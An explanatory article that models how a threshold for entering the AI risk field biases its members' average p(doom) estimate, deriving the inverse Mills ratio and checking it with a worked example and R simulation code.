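# How a threshold for entry biases the average risk estimate in the AI risk field: the truncated-normal model

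## The argument that AI risk researchers are selected for high estimates

The truncated-normal model of entry is a statistical model of how a field's average opinion can differ from what the evidence supports even when its members reason well. Here the field is AI risk, made up of the researchers, forecasters and advocates who work on the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. They often express that chance as a percentage, called "p(doom)". Some policymakers use these percentages as guidance, so it matters whether the average is too high or too low.

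No experiment settles how likely an AI catastrophe is, and people who read the same evidence reach different estimates. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, and three careful readers estimate 1%, 5% and 25%. The first chooses another career, and the second probably does too. The third thinks a 25% chance of catastrophe is worth changing careers for, and joins the field. Over thousands of readers, the field fills up with people who happened to overestimate the risk. They reasoned no worse than the people who stayed out, but because of this selection bias, a survey of them will produce an average well above 5%.

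### Optimists about timelines

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published an early version of the argument around 2015 in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. It concerns forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive rather than estimates of its danger. AI Impacts argued that these forecasts depend partly on knowledge of AI and partly on leanings that have little to do with knowledge, such as general optimism. People who start out optimistic about progress are more likely to go into AI, and the more optimistic among them are more likely to go on into artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that aims at human-level AI. Experts should therefore forecast earlier dates than equally well-informed random people would. AI Impacts added that the bias arises only to the extent that people forecast by personal judgement rather than by an explicit procedure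 that others can check. The same condition applies to risk estimates.

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared predictions by AGI researchers with those by other AI researchers, using a collection put together by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Among predictions made since 2000, the AGI researchers' median was eighteen years earlier, and about 85% of the AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than the median AI researcher did. The samples were small, though, as AI Impacts counted only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. Grace called the sorting of people into the two groups quick and imprecise, and the colleague who did it probably knew some of the prediction dates already.

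Grace also wrote that selection would make AGI researchers more optimistic than their colleagues "even if they are all reasonable and equally well informed". She considered two other explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may fall for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take. Or they may know more, because they work close enough to the research to see what is coming before others do. Which explanation is right matters in practice, since expertise is a reason to give AGI researchers extra weight and selection is a reason to give them less. Grace tried to separate the explanations by the shapes of the forecast curves. For instance, selection should make the AGI researchers look like the early end of the AI researchers, while the planning fallacy should shrink everybody's waiting time by some fraction. But all the explanations implied similar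 graphs, and all roughly fitted the data.

AI Impacts made the same admission about expertise. It called the size of the bias unclear but suggested an upper bound. It reasoned that several causes probably contribute to the gap between AGI and AI researchers' forecasts, and few obvious ones push the other way, so selection accounts for at most the whole gap, about two decades. That bound could be too low, because AI Impacts also granted that expertise could push forecasts in either direction. If knowing more about AGI made people expect it later, the selection effect would have to be larger than the gap to produce it.

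Publication adds a second filter, because not everyone with an opinion publishes it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* (May 2015) gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 mention it and the others have no reason to, so anyone who collects predictions from the books finds only early ones. By comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts estimated the effect of such filters at less than a decade.

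Later forecasts count somewhat in favour of the expertise explanation. The median prediction in the 2015 collection fell in the 2030s, which Grace thought alarmingly soon. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, reported that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave 50% by 2047. Dates that looked like a symptom of bias in 2015 therefore no longer look extreme. However, forecasters who take an interest in AI are a selected group too, as Todd noted of one such team.

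### Concern about risk

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), applied the argument to high risk estimates rather than early dates in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They listed reasons why forecasters might systematically overestimate the risk, starting with selection. They argued that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then hear that message constantly once they are in the field. A person who thinks a technology is overwhelmingly powerful can rationally think there is a serious chance that its effects will be bad.

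Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a priority, and that a high p(doom) may lead someone to take up forecasting. They added that this makes the community as a whole lean towards worry, but does not make individual forecasters biased.

In most fields such a bias would fade as people learned from their mistakes. Election forecasters who always favoured incumbents would discover their error within a few elections. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this does not happen in AI risk, because little evidence arrives that could change anyone's estimate, and because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely affects a forecaster's track record. They imagined a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would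 take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person does worse than one who reports the true probabilities. If they are right, people mostly keep the errors they had when they entered the field.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is weaker as a guide to the net bias. They acknowledged that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they held that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictive policies. That may be a sound political argument, but it does not help determine how far off the average estimate is, or in which direction, once all the biases are counted.

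Of the verbal arguments, Philip Trammell's comes closest to a formal model. Noosphere89 (2025) quoted it in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* on the forum LessWrong. Trammell imagined people who hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, for example that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent. Each listener judges the strength of the arguments with a random error that averages zero. Listeners who find them too weak leave. The rest raise their objections, hear a second round in reply, and so on. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments in depth believe the claim, even if most people picked at random would reject it if they had to hear every round.

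Raemon, a commenter on the post, objected that this counts critics like votes and ignores what they wrote. Raemon had spent four years reading replies from prominent sceptics and found that the replies missed the main points, which made the case for AI risk look stronger. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence, but thought that selection still limits how much anyone can learn from them. Raemon's objection seems fair for a reader with years to study the arguments, but it is less useful to someone who has only a list of the field's estimates, for whom the size of the selection effect matters most.

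Survey data on risk have the same problem that Grace met with dates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that capable AI systems would seek many of the same means, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals. The least worried experts also knew the least about such ideas. This correlation could arise because learning the ideas makes people worry, or because people who were never worried did not bother to learn them. Concern extends well beyond specialists, since 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone could agree with that whether they put the risk at 2% or 50%.

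### Why words are not enough

Everyone who makes the selection argument agrees that selection raises the field's average risk estimate, but nobody derives by how much. If the evidence supports a risk of 5%, a selection effect that raises the average to 6% hardly matters, but one that raises it to 35% would mean that most of the reported risk comes from selection.

The verbal argument also doesn't make clear what increases the effect. Wider disagreement among readers should presumably produce more extreme recruits, and so should a higher bar to entry, though it also lets in fewer people. Some of those who join will know about selection and lower their own estimates, though not necessarily by the right amount. Calculating the effect requires specifying who joins and how people's estimates vary. The model assumes that a person joins only if her own estimate exceeds a cutoff. It still needs a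 distribution of estimates and a suitable scale for them.

### The statistical terms

If a thousand people judge the length of a 20-metre hall by eye, and they have no common tendency to guess long or short, most guesses will land near 20, with fewer and fewer further out on either side. The guesses often form a symmetrical bell shape called a normal distribution. Its average and standard deviation define it completely, where the standard deviation measures how widely the guesses spread around the average. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, about 68% of the guesses lie between 18 and 22 metres, and about 95% between 16 and 24.

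If we now discard every guess of 22 metres or less, about 160 people remain. Their guesses form the right-hand tail of the bell curve, cut off at 22 metres, which statisticians call a truncated normal distribution. Their average guess is about 23 metres, which is 3 metres too high, even though their eyesight is the same as everyone else's.

Raw risk estimates do not fit a normal distribution, because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1 and a normal distribution has no limits. If a group's estimates average 5% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a normal distribution with those values would put about 31% of the group below zero. Real estimates also differ more by factors than by percentage points. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, described a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within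 five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Many such answers would be indistinguishable from zero on a percentage scale.

The usual remedy is to work in log-odds. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
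| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |

Log-odds fall without limit as a probability approaches 0 and rise without limit as it approaches 1, so a normal distribution of log-odds never produces an estimate below 0% or above 100%. A normal distribution of the logarithm of the probability would rule out negative estimates but still give some people estimates above 100%. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by equal factors. Going from 5% to 20% adds 1.56 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.75.

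There is also some reason to expect the log-odds of the estimates to follow a bell curve. People often estimate risk by multiplying several uncertain factors, and as titotal pointed out, the logarithm of a product of many factors with independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the high and low errors in that sum partly cancel, which produces the bell shape. For small probabilities, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the probability (−2.94 against −3.00 at 5%), so the same reasoning applies to log-odds. This is far from a proof, because the errors may not be independent. People copy each other's numbers, and titotal also counted groupthink among the sources of error.

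Averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging percentages. The average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the average of their log-odds is −2.30, which converts back to about 9%. The model averages log-odds throughout.

Suppose, as a reference case, that the evidence supports 5%, so that people's estimates centre on log-odds of −2.94, and that the standard deviation is 1.5. About two-thirds of people then hold estimates between 1.2% and 19%, and about 95% between 0.3% and 51%. A cutoff of 20% is just over one standard deviation above the centre.

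## The entry rule: a noisy estimate and a cutoff

The model describes a pool of people, meaning everyone who could have joined the field and formed an estimate of the risk. Two lines cover each of them:

x = θ + ε

enter if x > c

Here x is the person's private estimate, and θ (theta) is the benchmark, the estimate that the shared evidence supports. The error ε (epsilon) is the difference between the two. Errors are independent across people and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma), called the noise. People whose estimates exceed the cutoff c join the field and are called entrants. All of these quantities are in log-odds.

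*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses almost the same set-up for a different problem. Several well-meaning people each judge whether some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, would do more good than harm. Each judgement equals the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if the result is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has only a 16% chance of judging it positive, but among four people there is about an even chance that at least one does, even if nobody is biased. In that problem the highest estimate decides the outcome, whereas a field consists of everyone above the cutoff.

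In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia applied a similar rule to people who start businesses, and said it also fits career decisions. In their model, people estimate their own skill with some error and enter the market if the estimate is high enough. In simulated populations with no overconfidence on average, those who entered still tended to overestimate their skill. Hogarth and Karelaia concluded that surveys of active entrepreneurs cannot show that people in general are overconfident.

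### What the benchmark means

We can check a weather forecaster's 30% forecasts by counting how often it rained on those days, but we can't do this for an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes p(doom) as a subjective probability, with no historical data to draw on and no standard method of calculation. Even if no catastrophe happens, that won't show that an estimate of 5% was too high, just as rolling a four doesn't show that one in six was too high a probability for a six.

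The benchmark is therefore a claim about evidence. In a passage quoted in *Probability Interpretations*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson distinguished how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence from how strongly anyone believes it. Everyone could be certain of something the evidence makes unlikely. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a statistical version of this idea, the measurement error framework, in which each real forecaster measures an ideal forecaster's probability with an independent error that averages zero. In one version the errors apply to the log-odds, as they do here.

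So θ is the estimate of someone who weighs all the evidence available to the pool and makes no mistakes. The model measures bias relative to θ because it is the best estimate anyone could have reached when deciding whether to join.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar described the framework partly to criticise it. They thought philosophers could dispute whether a "true" probability exists, and found it hard to believe that forecasters observe one with independent noise. At best, they wrote, we have to imagine people applying the same procedures to the same data and making many small mistakes. They preferred to explain disagreement by the different information people use.

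*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with an example. A researcher tosses a coin twice, and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and answers 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one and answers in the same way. Over many rounds their answers vary equally, but only the forecaster who saw the real toss is responding to information about the outcome.

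The entry model treats all disagreement about AI risk as independent random error. If some of it comes from real information, such as unpublished experiments, then the entrants' high estimates partly reflect what they know, and the model overstates their error. This is Grace's expertise explanation. Random error and real information are hard to distinguish using forecasts of a single event. Even separating noise from bias in such forecasts is "difficult, arguably impossible" according to the 2021 paper, whose method needs forecasts of many events.

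A more radical objection is that the evidence doesn't support any single estimate of AI risk. The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* contrasts AI with asteroids. Under all reasonable theories, routine observations of orbits lead towards similar estimates of impact risk. But a theory on which AI leads to disaster and one on which it doesn't may predict the same events up to now. If so, those events don't favour either theory, and a reader's conclusion depends on her prior beliefs.

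A commenter replied that strong evidence is common, and that a sufficiently patient reasoner could settle the dispute using what people already know about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. That may be true of an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't help actual people much. Most of the model doesn't depend on who is right. Whatever value the pool's estimates centre on, the people above a cutoff will have a higher average estimate than the pool. If the evidence supports no single value, the difference is still there, but we can't call it an error.

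### Where the cutoff comes from

Suppose that joining the field costs a person K whether or not the danger is real. K might include lower pay, retraining and the career she gives up. If the danger is real, her work brings a benefit B, measured in the same units. If it isn't, her work achieves nothing. With a probability p that the danger is real, joining is worth pB − K on average, and staying out is worth zero. She should join if pB > K, or equivalently if

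p > K/B

If she values her contribution at five times what she gives up, then K/B = 0.2 and her cutoff is 20%. In log-odds, this cutoff is c = ln(K/(B−K)) = ln(1/4) ≈ −1.39.

Meteorologists have used this rule for decades. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, traced it to studies by Murphy in 1966 and 1977. If protection costs C and prevents a loss L from some event, protecting every time is cheaper on average than never protecting when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. Stephenson gave 1/10 as a typical ratio for people who use weather warnings.

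Doctors face the same kind of choice, and their cutoffs vary widely. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for the cutoff. It divides the harm of the treatment by the product of the treatment's effectiveness and the harm of the untreated disease, then multiplies the result by a factor for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with those of the disease.

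The formula is useful for career choices because it splits the benefit B into how bad the catastrophe would be and how much of that harm one person's work would prevent. Two people can agree about the probability and severity of the catastrophe and still choose differently because one of them doubts that the work helps.

Pay, status and outside options affect K instead. Say a programmer values her present job at 60 points, counting pay, status and enjoyment. A job in AI safety is worth 40 points to her on the same basis, before she considers any effect on the danger. K is the difference, 20 points. If she values her contribution at 100 points should the danger be real, her cutoff is 20%. Several things could change it:

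- Salaries in the field rise, so that the AI safety job is worth 50 points. K falls to 10 and the cutoff to 10%. A gain in status worth 10 points would do the same.
- Her present employer offers a promotion worth 10 points. K rises to 30 and the cutoff to 30%.
- She decides that her work would be only half as useful as she thought. B falls to 50 and the cutoff rises to 40%.
- The AI safety job becomes more attractive than her present one even without its effect on the danger. K is then negative, and she joins whatever she thinks of the risk.

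Few people do this calculation explicitly, but the model only requires them to act as though they had a cutoff. The model also doesn't imply that everyone with a high estimate joins. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25%, while their companies continue to develop AI. These three may have more to lose than most people by changing course, or may believe they can reduce the danger more from where they are.

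### The reference case

The reference case combines this 20% cutoff with a benchmark of 5% and noise of 1.5. The benchmark is hypothetical, though it resembles some published figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a Metaculus estimate from March 2026 that put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. The survey respondents and the Metaculus forecasters are both subject to selection, so neither figure can serve as the true benchmark.

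The noise of 1.5 is modest compared with the spread of some actual estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reported results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk ran from 0.25% to 12%. If the log-odds were normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 3, though some of the spread presumably reflects differences in information rather than noise.

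The share of the pool that enters depends on how far the cutoff lies above the benchmark, in units of noise. This distance is the standardised cutoff α (alpha):

α = (c − θ)/σ = 1.56/1.5 = 1.04

The share entering is 1 − Φ(α), where Φ(α) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point α standard deviations above its mean. For α = 1.04 this fraction is about 85%, so about 15% of the pool enters, or 150 people out of a thousand.

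Five invented members of the pool show how the rule works.

| Person | Error (ε) | Log-odds (x) | Estimate | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −2.6 | −5.54 | 0.4% | No |
| Boris | −1.5 | −4.44 | 1.2% | No |
| Carmen | +0.5 | −2.44 | 8% | No |
| Daniel | +1.6 | −1.34 | 21% | Yes |
| Esther | +2.0 | −0.94 | 28% | Yes |

The five errors add up to zero, so the group's average estimate is correct in log-odds. But a survey of the field would reach only Daniel and Esther, who both overestimate the risk. Carmen also overestimates it, but not by enough to join. Entry requires an error above +1.56, so nobody who underestimates the risk can get in. Two entrants out of five is more than the expected 15%, but about one in six groups of five would have at least two.

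Real self-selection can look far stronger than this. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 of them was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. Attending a talk takes only an evening, so the cutoff should be low. If everyone in the reference pool with an estimate above 5% had come, the median attendee would have put the risk at about 13%. With these numbers, the entry rule can't explain the whole gap. Kestin and Soares listed other possible causes, including the different populations, the two or more years between the surveys, and an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

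### The assumptions

The model gives everyone the same cutoff, even though people differ in salary, savings and ambition. A later section lets cutoffs vary. The model also leaves out employers, who turn away many people who want to join.

The model assumes that errors are normal and independent. Satopää and colleagues (2021) also assumed normality, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. They also justified it with an argument like titotal's about many independent factors, but added the condition that none of the factors is prone to extreme values. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives a reason for doubt, since it describes experts as divided between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Two camps could produce a distribution with two humps, and members of the same camp would tend to make the same mistakes.

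People in the model also take their own estimates at face value. Someone who knew about selection and knew how noisy her estimate was would lower it before deciding whether to enter. A later section allows for this adjustment.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody changes her mind after entering, and the evidence on this is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted the tournament's report as saying that few minds changed, although participants had months to argue and could earn money by persuading others. At the Harvard talk, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised theirs. None of the 10 self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. That was one event with one speaker, and the audience answered straight afterwards, perhaps under some social pressure. But if newcomers to the field also grow more worried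 as they learn the arguments, the field's average estimate will rise for a reason the model leaves out.

The model assumes that people's errors are independent and has no separate term for an error they share, so a shared error becomes part of θ. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken book adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. The pool's estimates now centre on 12.5% rather than 5%, and with the same cutoff about 35% of people enter instead of 15%. Someone who applied the formula to this pool would measure the entrants' bias from 12.5%, which leaves out the error from the book. Surveying more people wouldn't reveal that error.

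Hogarth and Karelaia could study shared errors because they knew each simulated entrepreneur's true skill. When they made the whole population underconfident by 0.9 standard deviations, 22% of entrants to their smallest market still failed. With AI risk, nobody knows the true value, and the shared error could make estimates too high or too low. If the evidence supported 20% while the pool's estimates centred on 5%, the entrants' estimates would on average be closer to 20% than those of the people who stayed out.

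## The entrants' average and the inverse Mills ratio

In the reference case, only people with an error above +1.56 in log-odds enter, so the entrants' average error is larger than 1.56. How much larger depends on how quickly the bell curve falls beyond the cutoff, and can be worked out exactly with basic calculus.

### The derivation

It helps to measure each person's error in units of noise:

z = (x − θ)/σ = ε/σ

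Someone with z = 2 has overestimated the risk by two standard deviations. Across the pool, z follows the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person enters if z exceeds the standardised cutoff α. The benchmark and the noise no longer appear explicitly, so one calculation covers every case.

The height of the standard normal curve at z is its density:

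φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π)

The area under the curve over any range is the share of the pool in that range. The total area is 1, so the area to the right of α, which is the share that enters, is 1 − Φ(α).

Removing everything to the left of α leaves a piece whose area is less than 1, so we have to scale it up before it can describe the entrants. The textbook chapter by Greene (2010), *Limited Dependent Variables*, has a simpler example of this step. Take numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the density is 1 throughout, and discard those below 1/3. Two-thirds of the numbers remain. Dividing the density by 2/3 raises it to 3/2, which brings the area back to 1, and the average is now 2/3 instead of 1/2. The same division gives the density of z among entrants:

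φ(z) / (1 − Φ(α)), for z > α

In the reference case the divisor is about 0.149. Beyond the cutoff the curve keeps its shape but becomes 6.7 times as tall.

To find the entrants' average z, we multiply each value of z by its density and integrate from α to infinity. The divisor is a constant, so the only integral we need is that of zφ(z). This looks unpromising, because φ(z) has no antiderivative in terms of elementary functions, a result that Gasull and Utzet (2013), in *Approximating Mills ratio*, trace back to Liouville in 1835. But the extra factor of z makes the problem easy. By the chain rule, differentiating e^(−z²/2) multiplies it by −z, so

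φ′(z) = −zφ(z)

That makes −φ(z) an antiderivative of zφ(z). The curve's height falls to zero as z goes to infinity, so the integral from α to infinity is

0 − (−φ(α)) = φ(α)

Sørensen (2019), in *Truncation, Censoring, and Selectivity*, suggests another route, the substitution y = z²/2, which turns the integral into that of e^(−y).

Dividing by the share entering gives the entrants' average z, called the inverse Mills ratio:

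λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

Since x = θ + σz, converting back to log-odds gives

entrants' average estimate = θ + σλ(α)

The selection bias is therefore σλ(α). Greene states this result as a theorem about any truncated normal distribution, and Lloyd proves it in the same way in *Endogenous Selection Models*. The formula also applies to the people judging a 20-metre hall by eye. Their estimates had a standard deviation of 2 metres and the cutoff was 22 metres, so α = 1. The inverse Mills ratio at 1 is about 1.53, so the average of the estimates above the cutoff is 20 + 2 × 1.53, or about 23 metres.

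### What the ratio measures

The inverse Mills ratio is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the area beyond it. By the rule for φ′(z), the curve drops with each small step to the right by z times its height times the length of the step. Across the whole tail, these drops add up to the height at the cutoff, because the curve falls toward zero. Their sum is also the total of z over the tail, weighted by the curve's height, so dividing it by the tail's area gives the average z of everyone beyond the cutoff.

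Engineers call this ratio the hazard rate. If 1,000 light bulbs are still working and 20 of them fail in the next hour, the hazard rate is 2% per hour. In the entry model, λ measures the share of entrants that a slightly higher cutoff would exclude. With λ = 1.56, as in the reference case, raising the cutoff by a hundredth of a standard deviation, from 20% to about 20.2%, excludes about 1.56% of them. So λ is large when many of the entrants are barely above the cutoff.

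For most distributions, the hazard rate differs from the average beyond a cutoff. Suppose light bulb lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with an average of one year. Cook (2026), in *Mills ratio and tail thickness*, points out that the Mills ratio is constant for this distribution, so an old bulb is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one. The hazard rate is always 1 per year, but bulbs that survive past three years last four years on average. The formula for the entrants' average therefore relies on errors being normal, and other distributions need their own calculation.

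### Mills's table and its relatives

The ratio takes its name from John P. Mills, who published a table in the journal *Biometrika* in 1926. His table gave the area divided by the height, so λ is its reciprocal, hence "inverse". The mathematics is much older. According to Gasull and Utzet, Laplace studied an equivalent function in 1805 while analysing how the atmosphere refracts light, and later authors discovered and rediscovered many of its properties. Laplace's work also leads to a way of calculating λ without a table:

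λ(α) = α + 1/(α + 2/(α + 3/(α + …)))

For positive α, this shows that λ is always larger than α, as it must be, because λ is an average of numbers that all exceed α. The method works well for high cutoffs. At α = 3.09, stopping at successive stages gives 3.41, 3.36 and 3.37, and the last of these is correct to two decimal places. At the reference case's α of 1.04, the same stages give 2.00, 1.38 and 1.68, and the last is still 0.12 above the correct value of 1.56.

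Economists mostly know the ratio from James Heckman's method for correcting regressions on selected samples. Animal breeders use the same numbers but call them the selection intensity. If a farmer breeds only from the fastest-growing 10% of her pigs, the selection intensity is how many standard deviations those pigs' average growth rate is above the herd's. *9.5.1 Appendix*, from the Dutch agricultural knowledge site Groen Kennisnet, lists it for selected shares from 0.01% to 50%. The table below gives some of the same values to two decimal places, with the heights and cutoffs that produce them.

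| Share entering | Standardised cutoff (α) | Height at the cutoff, φ(α) | Inverse Mills ratio (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.399 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.280 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.175 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.103 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.0267 | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.00337 | 3.37 |

In each row, λ is the height divided by the share entering. Even when half the pool enters, the entrants overestimate by 0.8 standard deviations on average. Anyone who knows what share of the pool entered can look up λ in the table without knowing the benchmark or the cutoff, but must know the noise to convert λ into a bias in log-odds.

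Some of the selected pigs' advantage is genetic, and their offspring inherit it. The rest comes from things like good feed and luck and disappears in the next generation, so the formula for genetic progress in *selection intensity*, a set of notes on breeding, multiplies the selection intensity by the accuracy of selection. In the entry model, by contrast, everything that distinguishes entrants from the rest of the pool is error. If the entrants forgot their estimates and formed new ones from the same evidence, with new, independent errors, their average would return to 5%.

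### The reference case

In the reference case α is 1.04, and the rest is arithmetic:

- The height of the curve at the cutoff is 0.2326, and the share entering is 0.1495.
- λ = 0.2326/0.1495 = 1.56
- The selection bias is 1.5 × 1.56 = 2.33.
- The benchmark is −2.94, so the entrants' average is −2.94 + 2.33 = −0.61.
- Converted to a probability, this is 1/(1 + e^0.61), or about 35%.

Groen Kennisnet's table gives 1.554 for a selected share of 15%. This is consistent with a λ of about 1.56, because the reference share is very slightly smaller than 15% and λ rises as the share falls. The distance from benchmark to cutoff in log-odds is almost the same number, also 1.56, but this is a coincidence, as the two have different units and usually differ.

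So a field that formed this way would centre on 35% when the evidence supports 5%. The odds rise roughly tenfold, from 1:19 to about 1:1.8. Two-thirds of the bias is the distance to the cutoff, which every entrant's estimate must reach. The other third is the amount by which entrants exceed the cutoff, which averages 0.78.

The real field's bias may be quite different, because the benchmark is hypothetical and the noise is a guess. But the example shows that selection can produce a very large bias without extreme inputs.

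The 35% is the average log-odds converted back into a probability. Surveys usually report a median or a mean of the percentages, and those come out differently:

| Summary | Whole pool | Entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 5% | 31% |
| Average log-odds, converted back | 5% | 35% |
| Mean of the percentages | 10% | 36% |

The entrants' median is lower than their average because most of their estimates are fairly close to the cutoff, while a few are far above it. About one entrant in six thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not. Daniel and Esther, the invented entrants with estimates of 21% and 28%, are both in the lower half of the field.

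Even a survey of the entire pool, with no selection, would produce the 10% mean in the bottom row, because errors that cancel in log-odds don't cancel in percentages. An error of +1.5 in log-odds raises an estimate from 5% to 19%, a gain of 14 percentage points, while an error of −1.5 lowers it to 1.2%, a loss of about 4. The survey of AI researchers also had a mean (16.2%) above its median (5%). Comparing a field's mean percentage with a benchmark of 5% therefore combines this effect with the effect of selection. In the reference case, selection raises the mean from 10% to 36%.

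Incomes behave similarly. Greene discusses a newspaper report on the 2% of American households with incomes of at least $100,000, whose average income was $142,000. Assuming that the logarithm of income is normally distributed, he inferred a mean of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. With his estimates, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about $136,000 for the rich households and $18,000 for all households. These figures are lower than the means because a few very large incomes raise the mean much more than they affect the average logarithm.

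### Checking the formula by simulation

Readers who distrust the calculus can check the result by creating a large imaginary pool and applying the entry rule to it. In the free statistical language R, this takes a few lines:

```
theta  <- qlogis(0.05)     # benchmark in log-odds
cutoff <- qlogis(0.20)     # cutoff in log-odds
sigma  <- 1.5              # noise

x <- rnorm(1000000, theta, sigma)   # a million private estimates
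entrants <- x[x > cutoff]

length(entrants) / length(x)   # share entering: about 0.149
mean(entrants) - theta         # selection bias: about 2.33
plogis(mean(entrants))         # average log-odds, converted: about 0.35
mean(plogis(entrants))         # mean of percentages: about 0.36
```

The function qlogis converts probabilities to log-odds, and plogis converts them back. With a million people, the simulated bias should nearly always be within 0.01 of the formula's 2.33.

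A spreadsheet works too. Copying =NORM.INV(RAND(), -2.944, 1.5) into 10,000 cells produces 10,000 private estimates, of which about 1,500 will exceed the cutoff of −1.386. The average of those above the cutoff should usually be within about 0.03 of −0.61. Changing the standard deviation (1.5) or the cutoff shows how the bias responds.

The R expression dnorm(qnorm(1 − s))/s gives λ for any share s, so readers can use it to check the table. The NAG numerical library also has a function for λ, *g01mbf (mills_ratio)*, which returns the reciprocal of Mills's ratio despite its name.

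### Why surveying more entrants does not help

Averaging many independent guesses is normally a good way to get rid of error, because high and low guesses cancel. This only works if the errors average zero among the people surveyed. In the reference case, the entrants' errors are all positive and average +2.33, so no low guesses cancel the high ones.

The error in the average of n randomly chosen entrants has two parts. The first is sampling error, which depends on who happens to be in the sample. Entrants' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.66 (less than half the pool's), so the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.66/√n. The second is the selection bias, σλ(α), which doesn't depend on n.

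| Entrants surveyed | Sampling error (standard deviation) | Selection bias | Range containing 95% of survey averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.13 | 2.33 | 30% to 41% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 2.33 | 32% to 38% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 2.33 | 34.9% to 35.5% |

A bigger survey of entrants estimates their average more precisely, but it doesn't correct for the difference between their average and the whole population's. Nicholls illustrates this with heights in *The Big Data Paradox in COVID Surveys*. Measuring 1,000 men gives too high a figure for the average height of a population, and measuring a million men only gives a better estimate of how tall men are.

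The danger is that the larger survey also looks more trustworthy. Meng (2018) named this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In a large American election survey, he found that, on average, the more voters a state had, the further Donald Trump's actual vote share lay outside the margin of error that the survey implied.

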